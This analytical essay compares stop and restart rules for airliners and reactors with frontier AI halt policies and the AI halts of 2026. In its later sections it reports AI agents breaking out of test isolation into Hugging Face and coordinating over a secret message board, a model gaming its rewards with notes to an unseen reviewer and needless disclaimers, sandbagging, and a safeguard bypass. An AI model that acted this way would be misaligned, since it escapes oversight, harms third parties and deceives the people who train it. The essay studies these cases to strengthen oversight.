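A restart can be much faster when the problem is mainly with one part. On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan after one of its batteries failed. The FAA grounded the aircraft that day, and other regulators soon did the same, which stopped all 50 in service. Boeing had predicted that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two had failed in under 52,000.

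The FAA approved Boeing's modification on 19 April, and airlines resumed flights later that month. Boeing put more insulation between the battery's cells, changed the charger, and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board did not finish its investigation until November 2014. It concluded that a short circuit inside one cell had started the Boston fire, but could not establish for certain what had caused the short circuit.

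The aircraft could return to service before anyone knew the cause because the box was supposed to keep a fire from harming the aircraft if another cell failed for any reason. In January 2014, a cell overheated in a 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the damage stayed inside the box. One incident on the ground is limited evidence, but it suggests that the modification could contain a failure it had not prevented.

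The FAA had also begun a wider review of how Boeing designed and built the 787 and how the agency oversaw that work. The review finished in March 2014, almost a year after the aircraft returned to service. It found the design sound but recommended improvements at both Boeing and the FAA. The FAA had evidently decided that it could let the aircraft fly again before settling questions about the organisations.

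### Fixing a defect and changing an organisation

Engineers can test a repair directly. They can set a battery on fire and see whether its box contains the fire, and the result will be much the same whoever runs the test. It is much harder to test whether managers will listen to a worried mechanic two years from now, especially while inspectors are watching them.

| Halt | What the operator or manufacturer mainly had to show | Approximate length |
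|---|---|---|
| 737-9, 2024 | Each aircraft had passed an inspection | 3 weeks |
| 787, 2013 | A modified battery was safe | 3 months |
| Peach Bottom, from 1987 | Managers and operators had changed | 2 years |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, from 2021 | Security and its management had improved | 2 years 8 months |
| Fort Calhoun, from 2011 | Equipment and management had both improved | 2 years 8 months |

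These cases differ in many other ways, and Fort Calhoun also had to recover from a flood. But the pattern makes sense, because people need time to show that they have changed their habits. Suppose a badly run plant has a serious management lapse twice a year on average. Even if nothing changes, it has a 61% chance of getting through any three months without one. Its chance of getting through 18 months without one is about 5%.

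Fort Calhoun's operator had this problem when it tried to show that its engineers no longer overlooked design errors. Its review of new modifications covered a period ending only two or three months after it revised its procedures, which the inspectors considered too short. It also reviewed eight engineering changes. If one change in ten still contained an error, even a perfect review of eight would have had a 43% chance of finding none.

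A halt also removes some of the evidence for a restart. The NRC warns that many of its performance indicators mean little during a long shutdown and stay unreliable for some time after a restart. At Fort Calhoun, many of the newer staff had never seen the reactor running. The company could show they had attended training, but not how they would respond to a real alarm at full power.

### Why joint failure requires both kinds of proof

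In the earlier invented example of a $100 billion accident, only the plant with both weaknesses was dangerous enough to halt. Its operator could therefore argue that the plant should be allowed to restart as soon as the pumps were repaired.

But equipment wears out. Even if the repairs make the plant safe enough on the day it restarts, the managers who let the old pumps decay may do the same with the new ones. The operator also supplies much of the evidence that the repairs worked, so the regulator needs some reason to trust the operator's records. Changing only the managers is no better, because the pumps would still be broken. An operator in joint failure should therefore have to prove that it has fixed both its equipment and its management. Similarly, the European Union asks for evidence about both an airline and its regulator before lifting a ban.

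Pressure to restart mostly weakens the evidence that the organisation has improved. Each month of a shutdown costs money, and an operator can often speed up a repair by hiring more people, but not a year of good behaviour. The regulator is also under pressure, because the NRC expects overseeing one plant under Chapter 0350 to require staff from all four of its regions. Both sides may therefore settle for evidence that is quicker to collect, such as new policies, completed training and surveys taken a few months apart.

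Fort Calhoun's own manual on investigating faults ranked new procedures and training among the weakest remedies because they depend on people responding properly. It also warned that such remedies are easy to complete and that "the regulators seem to buy off on them".

Restarting a plant in stages is better than keeping it shut until its managers have proved themselves, because some of that proof can come only from running it. In October 2013, Fort Calhoun's staff heated the plant to its normal temperature and pressure without starting the reactor, which let inspectors check for leaks and watch the crew at work. Regulators can also set conditions that last long after the restart. When the NRC let Davis-Besse restart in 2004, it required outside assessments of the plant's safety culture and operations every year for five years.

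Failing to meet these conditions needs to have consequences, because a regulator loses much of its leverage once the plant is earning money again. Fort Calhoun's eight unfinished promises show how long such work can be delayed. The FAA kept more leverage over Boeing after letting the 737-9 fly again in January 2024. It limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month until it was satisfied with the company's quality control, and the limit stayed in place until October 2025.

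## Stop rules written for advanced AI

A reactor or airliner needs a regulator's permission to operate, which the regulator can limit or later withdraw. The United States and the European Union do not require a licence to train or release a frontier AI model. The companies that build the models have therefore written most of the rules for stopping them, and each company usually decides whether its own rule applies.

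Nuclear rules concentrate on whether the protections work, because a reactor that loses its cooling is always dangerous. With AI, developers first have to test whether a model can do catastrophic harm. Most AI stop rules therefore begin with a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous that a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Under these rules, developers assess whether their protections are good enough only once a model reaches the threshold.

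### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, adopted its first policy on catastrophic risk in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

That promise had most of the parts of a stop rule. The trigger was a dangerous capability, the action was to stop training or hold back a release, and the restart condition was working safeguards. The decision-maker was the weak part, because Anthropic judged its own models.

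The triggers became looser over time. In October 2024, Anthropic changed its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Previously, a model that reached it automatically required stronger safeguards, but after the change it only prompted more testing. The company also stopped specifying its tests in advance, and instead required its staff to make a case that a model was well short of the thresholds. It reasoned that fixed tests might miss new dangers or be too cautious. That is plausible, but outsiders can check a fixed test more easily than a case the company makes to itself.

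In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop regardless of what its competitors did, and its commitments now depend on their actions. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if Anthropic paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. People disagree about whether a company that pauses alone makes the world less safe.

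### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains two commitments to delay development and deployment. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff or that come with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress.

Anthropic makes two commitments to delay. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

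Neither commitment covers what may be the most worrying case. Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and a careless rival is two months behind. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it lacks a clear lead and the rival can't make a strong argument for safety.

Uncertainty about rivals also favours continuing. Suppose three rivals are close to such a model, all with excellent safeguards, and Anthropic has a 70% chance of obtaining strong evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it has only a 34% chance of obtaining strong evidence about all three. Without that evidence, the commitment to match them does not apply.

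The commitment for a company in the lead also has an odd restart condition. Anthropic may resume when it has its safety argument, or when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival's progress can therefore end the halt even if the model is no safer. This follows from Anthropic's view that pausing achieves little if others carry on, but a nuclear regulator would not let a reactor restart because another company had started one.

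Anthropic also wrote that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. In a note on the April update, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had always been free to pause. That freedom is not a stop rule, because no trigger requires the company to pause and nobody can tell when it has failed to comply.

The threshold for a highly capable model is hard to measure. One of its two tests requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice the previous rate, and to find it plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

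In July, Anthropic clarified that a model does not meet this test if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, so that overall progress stays steady. The company conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, it had written that ruling out that a model met an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals would create much of the risk anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information, or if the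 trust asks for a review. These reviewers can publish their criticisms but cannot stop the model.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a more direct instruction to stop. It covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI chose them partly because the resulting harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

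Each area has a High threshold and a more serious Critical one. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI's framework would let development resume once the safeguards are "specified", which, read by itself, would require only that someone had written them down. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, which suggests that they must also work. As of April 2025, the framework gave no Critical standard, because OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

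A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In self-improvement, one test is whether AI has cut the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for example to four weeks, and kept it there for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have produced about three generations before the model met that test. An earlier warning sign, an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, might also trigger the halt.

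OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees those decisions. The group must try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. That requirement is reasonable for small problems, but it makes a full halt the group's least likely recommendation.

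OpenAI can also weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI's instruction to halt, unlike Anthropic's commitments, applies whatever competitors do, but a competitor's release can lower the standard that OpenAI's safeguards have to meet.

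OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was already revising its rules by then. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. A company that rewrites its thresholds as its models reach them may be learning from experience or giving itself more freedom. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which, because the same people set the limits, measure the models and revise the limits.

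### OpenAI's half-hour rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a newer rule for stopping individual jobs, which resembles a reactor's technical limits more closely than the company's other rules do. Automated monitors watch OpenAI's more capable models while they use software tools in training and testing. If the monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

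To stop the model under this rule, staff only have to show that they cannot rule out in time that it is doing something dangerous. At Davis-Besse, by contrast, the NRC let the reactor keep running because its staff did not expect an accident. The stop rule is sensible because a needless pause wastes some computing time, while a missed one might let a model break into another company's network. Even a small chance of danger therefore justifies stopping.

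OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's system for controlling research jobs, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to pause it. The output also stops if the control system itself fails. Most of the delay comes before the decision. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors picking up troubling activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to respond. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the activity is detected, which is a long time for software that can attack a network.

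The half-hour rule has no published restart condition. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* is clearer about a different kind of control. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The eventual goal is a safety case, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Missing evidence would then count against the developer, as in a licence application. But OpenAI would still be judging its own application, and it called safety cases an aspiration.

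### Google DeepMind's control over release

Google DeepMind's main point of control is the decision whether to release a model. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, identifies Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Under the 2025 versions, a model that had reached one of these levels could go on general release only after a company governance body had judged its safety case adequate. Version 3.0 extended this kind of review to some large-scale uses inside Google.

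Withholding a release puts the burden of proof on the developer, as a licence application does. But it does not stop training, and a model can do damage before release if it escapes from a test or someone steals it.

The April 2026 update added lower levels that Google also tracks. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, described them as tiers below Google's red lines. These tiers could serve the same purpose as the limits on a reactor's backup pumps, which require action while the plant still has some safety margin.

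*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, welcomed the framework's new levels and stronger security standard but found its new governance section thin. The framework still depended on judgments made inside the company, with limited accountability to anyone outside it.

### What European law can stop

The EU's AI Act has three provisions on stopping, which apply to different people. Articles 14 and 26 concern high-risk systems, such as those companies use to screen job applicants or run critical infrastructure. Article 93 concerns general-purpose models, which include frontier AI.

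Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that their overseers can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". It does not specify when overseers should do so or, as Perez points out, what happens if the system evades the stop. An AI agent can act through several companies' computers at once, so stopping one part may leave the rest running.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to suspend it, and to tell the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or basic rights. The threshold is low, which suits an emergency, but the duty falls on the organisation using the system, which may know little about how it works. A hospital can notice that a diagnostic tool gives strange answers, but it probably can't tell that the underlying model has learned to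 hide its mistakes.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the date when these two duties would start to apply to most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that by up to 16 months.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act is the closest that EU law comes to a regulator's power to ground an aircraft. It lets the European Commission request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model when the Commission considers this "necessary and appropriate". If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

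The article sets no numerical threshold or event that obliges the Commission to act. The Commission may take a milder measure, asking a company for extra safeguards, if an official evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk across the EU. Before making a request, the Commission may negotiate with the company and make its promises binding. This could work like the NRC's letter to a plant in Column 4, but negotiation may take too long in an emergency.

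The EU's Code of Practice for these models has a fuller stop rule. Companies sign the code voluntarily, as one way to show they comply with the Act. Under Measure 4.2, they "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they determine its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must add safeguards, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again before going on.

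Measure 4.2 therefore has a trigger, an action and a restart condition, and unlike Anthropic's commitments it does not depend on what competitors do. But each company proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk and applies them to its own model. The Commission can examine that work, as the NRC can examine a power company's risk calculations, but the company makes the first decision.

### Reporting in the United States

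The main American state laws on frontier AI require companies to report problems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits that ban.

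Reports can help a regulator decide whether to stop a system, but neither state has given a regulator the power to do so. Perez found that state laws on AI generally impose duties to report, assess or disclose, and give no one the power to interrupt a system.

California's law may still give some force to a company's own stop rule, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation of its published framework. The fine is small, at less than 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue, because the law counts only developers with revenue above $500 million a year as large.

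The legal force of a promise to stop also depends on which document contains it. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law and describes it as overlapping with the Preparedness Framework only in some areas. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company might therefore break no law by breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy.

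At the federal level, Executive Order 14,409, signed in June 2026, recognises risks from frontier models but does not establish who may order a halt. It expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Its firmest measure is an instruction to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, which applies only after the harm has occurred. When the government forced the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 later that month, it had to use export controls.

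### Korea, Vietnam and the bills in Congress

The governments of Korea and Vietnam have clearer powers. Under Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, a government agency may request an "emergency shutdown" of an AI service to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body, and the provider must comply unless it has a good reason not to. Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, developers and suppliers must fix, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require suspension.

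Both countries' rules suit a visible emergency better than a slow decline. In Korea, for example, a robot injuring people would justify a shutdown, but a company having stopped reading its own monitoring alerts probably would not.

In the United States, members of Congress have introduced two bills about halting AI. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, dates from July 2026. By October, Congress had not enacted it or any other law creating a federal system for stopping AI. Perez objects to the term "kill switch" because it makes stopping AI sound like only an engineering problem, when lawmakers also have to decide who may order a stop, on what evidence, and who is accountable for a mistake.

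Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026), it would outlaw AI far beyond human ability and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The bill applies based on capability, so a well-supervised developer would have to stop along with a careless one. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

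### How the rules compare

The table compares the main rules on the five parts of a stop rule, with trigger and threshold combined. The last column shows whether poor oversight could activate the rule without evidence that the model is dangerous.

| Rule | Trigger and threshold | Who judges | Action | Restart condition | Is poor oversight enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Highly capable model, plus strong evidence about competitors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Delay development and deployment | Strong safety argument, safeguards that match competitors', or loss of the lead | No |
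| OpenAI, Critical threshold | Extreme capability in one of three areas | OpenAI's leadership, with advice | Halt further development | Safeguards specified | No |
| OpenAI, half-hour rule | Likely security violation that staff cannot rule out in 30 minutes | Safety, security and research teams | Pause the activity | None published | Only after an alert |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level | Governance body in the company | Withhold release | Adequate safety case | No |
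| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | Person overseeing the system | Be able to stop it | None | No trigger |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Reason to think normal use is a risk | Organisation using the system | Suspend use | None | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Withdrawal "necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Not specified | Possibly |
| EU Code, Measure 4.2 | Risk unacceptable, or soon will be | The company | Do not proceed; withdraw if necessary | New assessment finds the risk acceptable | Possibly |
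| Korea, emergency shutdown | Urgent danger to life or body | Government agency | Stop the service | Incomplete | No |
| Vietnam, AI law | Serious incident | Developer, supplier or authorities | Suspend or withdraw | Incomplete | No |

Perez's survey covers forty instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, only seven of which contain binding requirements to stop. None of the forty fully explains the conditions for restart, how the companies involved should coordinate a stop, or what evidence they must preserve. The operator of an AI system would therefore have to work out much of this during the emergency, whereas a reactor operator can look it all up in advance.

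Perez also looked at whether people stop harmful AI systems in practice. Two language models from different companies classified about 1,400 reported incidents, of which 1,213 remained after screening. In about 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. When a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal authority for harms involving information, money or society, and mostly the technical means for physical harm and AI agents.

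Some harm is over before anyone notices it, so the 80% figure does not mean that four in five incidents needed a stop. The split between legal and technical gaps is more useful, because it suggests that giving a regulator the power to halt AI agents would achieve little if nobody had built a reliable way to stop them.

### Can weak oversight alone trigger a halt?

The companies have a reasonable argument for considering a model's capability first. Unlike a reactor, a model can be too weak to cause a catastrophe. If it cannot help anyone make a weapon or attack a power grid, poor supervision will not make it catastrophic, and halting it would have drawbacks and little benefit.

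The weakness in this argument is that the developer needs good oversight to know what its model can do. A company with careless testers may report that a model is below the threshold when it is not. The model can also make the tests misleading. OpenAI's framework covers "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse on a safety test than it would in real use, and requires testers to overcome it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Anthropic warns that once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, they may be able to manipulate the evidence.

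Oversight does matter in these policies once a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's recommendations for highly capable models include controls that would stop even the company's chief executive from misusing one. If Anthropic were in the lead and lacked such controls, it might be unable to make its safety argument and would then have to delay. OpenAI says it has a Critical threshold for self-improvement partly because present oversight is weak and new risks might appear faster than people could identify them. But the trigger is still the model's ability or the speed of progress, not a decline in the company's monitoring.

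No company has a rule like the last column of the NRC's matrix, under which repeated management failures are themselves a reason to stop. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy, and the company promises to investigate. If it confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board and may tell the public, but the policy doesn't require it to halt. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days late, and the next version of its policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The delay did little harm, but a company that sets its own deadlines can extend them after missing one.

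Public rules leave slightly more room to stop a model because oversight has failed. The Commission could conceivably use Article 93 against a company whose monitoring had collapsed, because the power to withdraw a model does not require proof of a particular capability. It would probably have to explain why a fine or a demand for improvements was not enough. Under the EU Code, companies must leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments and safeguards. A company that could no longer tell what its model was doing might therefore be unable to find the risk acceptable and would then have to stop, but the company itself makes that judgment.

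Recent proposals would give oversight a larger role. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed principles for legislation in his second essay on pacing AI development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies who have the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to slow all frontier AI development. Evaluators with that access could notice a decline in monitoring long before any model reached a capability threshold.

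OpenAI went further in one respect on 30 November, when it proposed shared thresholds that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org. The first check would be how well people can monitor a model. A developer that failed it would have to stop there even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold would be or what evidence would pass the check. Developers would also have to agree on who reviews that evidence and who can require a pause.

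## AI systems halted or slowed in 2026

Developers and the US government halted or delayed frontier AI models several times in 2026, but the trigger was set in advance by a published rule in only one case. In the other cases, managers or officials decided during the event how much evidence was enough, how much to stop and when to restart.

For an AI model, robustness includes the safeguards that block dangerous requests, the isolated computers where developers test it, and the training meant to keep it within its instructions. Oversight includes monitoring what the model does, and the staff and officials who respond.

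### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

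A report by Amazon researchers prompted the US government's directive to suspend access to Fable 5. The researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Perez notes that the government has neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis.

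Anthropic found that every other model it tested could write the same code, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the halt removed little risk, because an attacker could have used another model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. The government could reasonably have worried that more bypasses would follow the one that surfaced within three days of release, but it disclosed no finding that outsiders could assess.

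The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and prompt notice of serious bypasses.

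According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that good, it is unclear what the halt needed to fix. Perez still regards the staged return as a useful example of a structured reopening, which most AI rules neglect. But its conditions were negotiated and were not publicly available on 12 June. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce".

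### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices, citing security concerns, asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI's own evidence did not require a delay under its framework. Sol, the most powerful version, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore put Sol below the Critical threshold, though it acknowledged that such tests cannot cover every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

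On 26 June, OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states that the company had told the government who the partners were, but Fortune (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first. Requiring that approval would make the arrangement close to a licence rather than a form of reporting. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent, arguing that it kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

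The government cleared a wider launch on about 7 July, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and OpenAI released the model two days later. Neither published a standard that the model had to meet. Perez attributes the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements, so OpenAI could apparently have refused, though Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier gave it good reason not to.

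### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Also on 7 July, OpenAI resumed some internal cybersecurity tests. Within a week, AI agents in those tests had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, but some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

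Hugging Face stopped the intrusion into its own systems after its monitoring, which used AI to separate real attacks from false alarms, detected unauthorised access. Its security staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know which model was responsible, but the owner of a network can shut out an intruder without proving who it is.

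Hugging Face first tried to use other companies' leading commercial models to investigate the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. A safeguard that makes one system more robust can therefore slow down the people trying to stop another.

Hugging Face also had no power over the agents on OpenAI's side. They kept working there until 19 July and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. On 20 July, OpenAI linked them to the intrusion. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report describe several chances to stop the agents that the company had missed by then.

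| Date | Warning | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handle the July incident do not learn of the message board's significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required |
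| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of a shared software service | Staff take the service offline and block the known flaws; tests resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flags suspicious use of credentials | OpenAI begins stopping the tests and widens its investigation |

Both robustness and oversight failed in this case. The isolation was not robust because it depended on a shared service in which the agents kept finding new flaws. People also saw signs of the danger but did not recognise them or pass them on. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signs could have prompted it to respond sooner.

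The restart on 7 July was a particular mistake. OpenAI had repaired the service, but the leaders in charge did not yet understand that agents meant to work separately had been cooperating. By the next day, the agents had found another way to communicate and reach the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days in total at OpenAI to study what happened for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Perez's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack.

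After the intrusion, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model (OpenAI, 2026). It kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, and later testing led it to believe that the public version's safeguards would have prevented the intrusion.

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

Right after the intrusion, OpenAI also paused its own research in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, and it reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

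A second trigger was Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI was preparing for release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, but continued development that did.

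OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger, a sensible standard of evidence that is close to the NRC's test of reasonable assurance. OpenAI also said that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. That was only limited reassurance, because Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that another model from the same family had used material left by earlier agents to give itself administrator access.

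The pause followed OpenAI's framework only in part. The framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. A partial halt fits that rule if the new security requirements count as the specified safeguards. But although OpenAI had set the trigger for a halt in advance, it wrote these conditions for restarting during the summer, once the problem had arisen.

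OpenAI decided for itself what met the new standard. On 18 August, it said a significant number of activities would stay on hold until staff moved them to more secure systems. Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. It restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra, on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

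Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face intrusion. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of the runs, and Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI had corrected the known fault, but a test modelled on one accident may not detect faults that could cause a different one.

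OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published with the release, described stronger protections against misuse and harmful actions by the model itself. Semafor reported that only businesses would get access at first, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems.

### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic had halted some of its own work earlier in the year but did not describe this in detail until 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, the company saw signs that Mythos Preview, an earlier model then in training, was learning to cheat. The model was writing notes to a reviewer whom nobody had mentioned and adding needless disclaimers to earn a reward intended for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the exercises that had taught this behaviour, and resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour began.

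AI developers, unlike reactor owners, can restore a copy of the system saved before the fault. This helps only if someone notices the fault, and it cannot undo anything the model has already done to other people's computers.

In April, Anthropic began a freeze of about a month on all changes to its production training environments, the exercises in which models earn rewards for completing tasks. Staff had been creating environments faster than they could check them. The company had also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. That can teach a model to hide its reasoning, making the model harder to monitor.

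During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for faults. Each had to be repaired and recertified before another training run could use it. Anthropic's published policy did not require the freeze, which is the only one of the year's halts that began mainly because a company saw its own oversight falling behind. The number of faults suggests that the company was right to stop.

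However, the freeze came late. An error exposed about 8% of Mythos's chains of thought to the training rewards and also affected two other models before anyone noticed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticised Anthropic for not reworking its process after an earlier error of the same kind. Repeated failure to prevent a known problem is one of the NRC's three examples of unacceptable performance.

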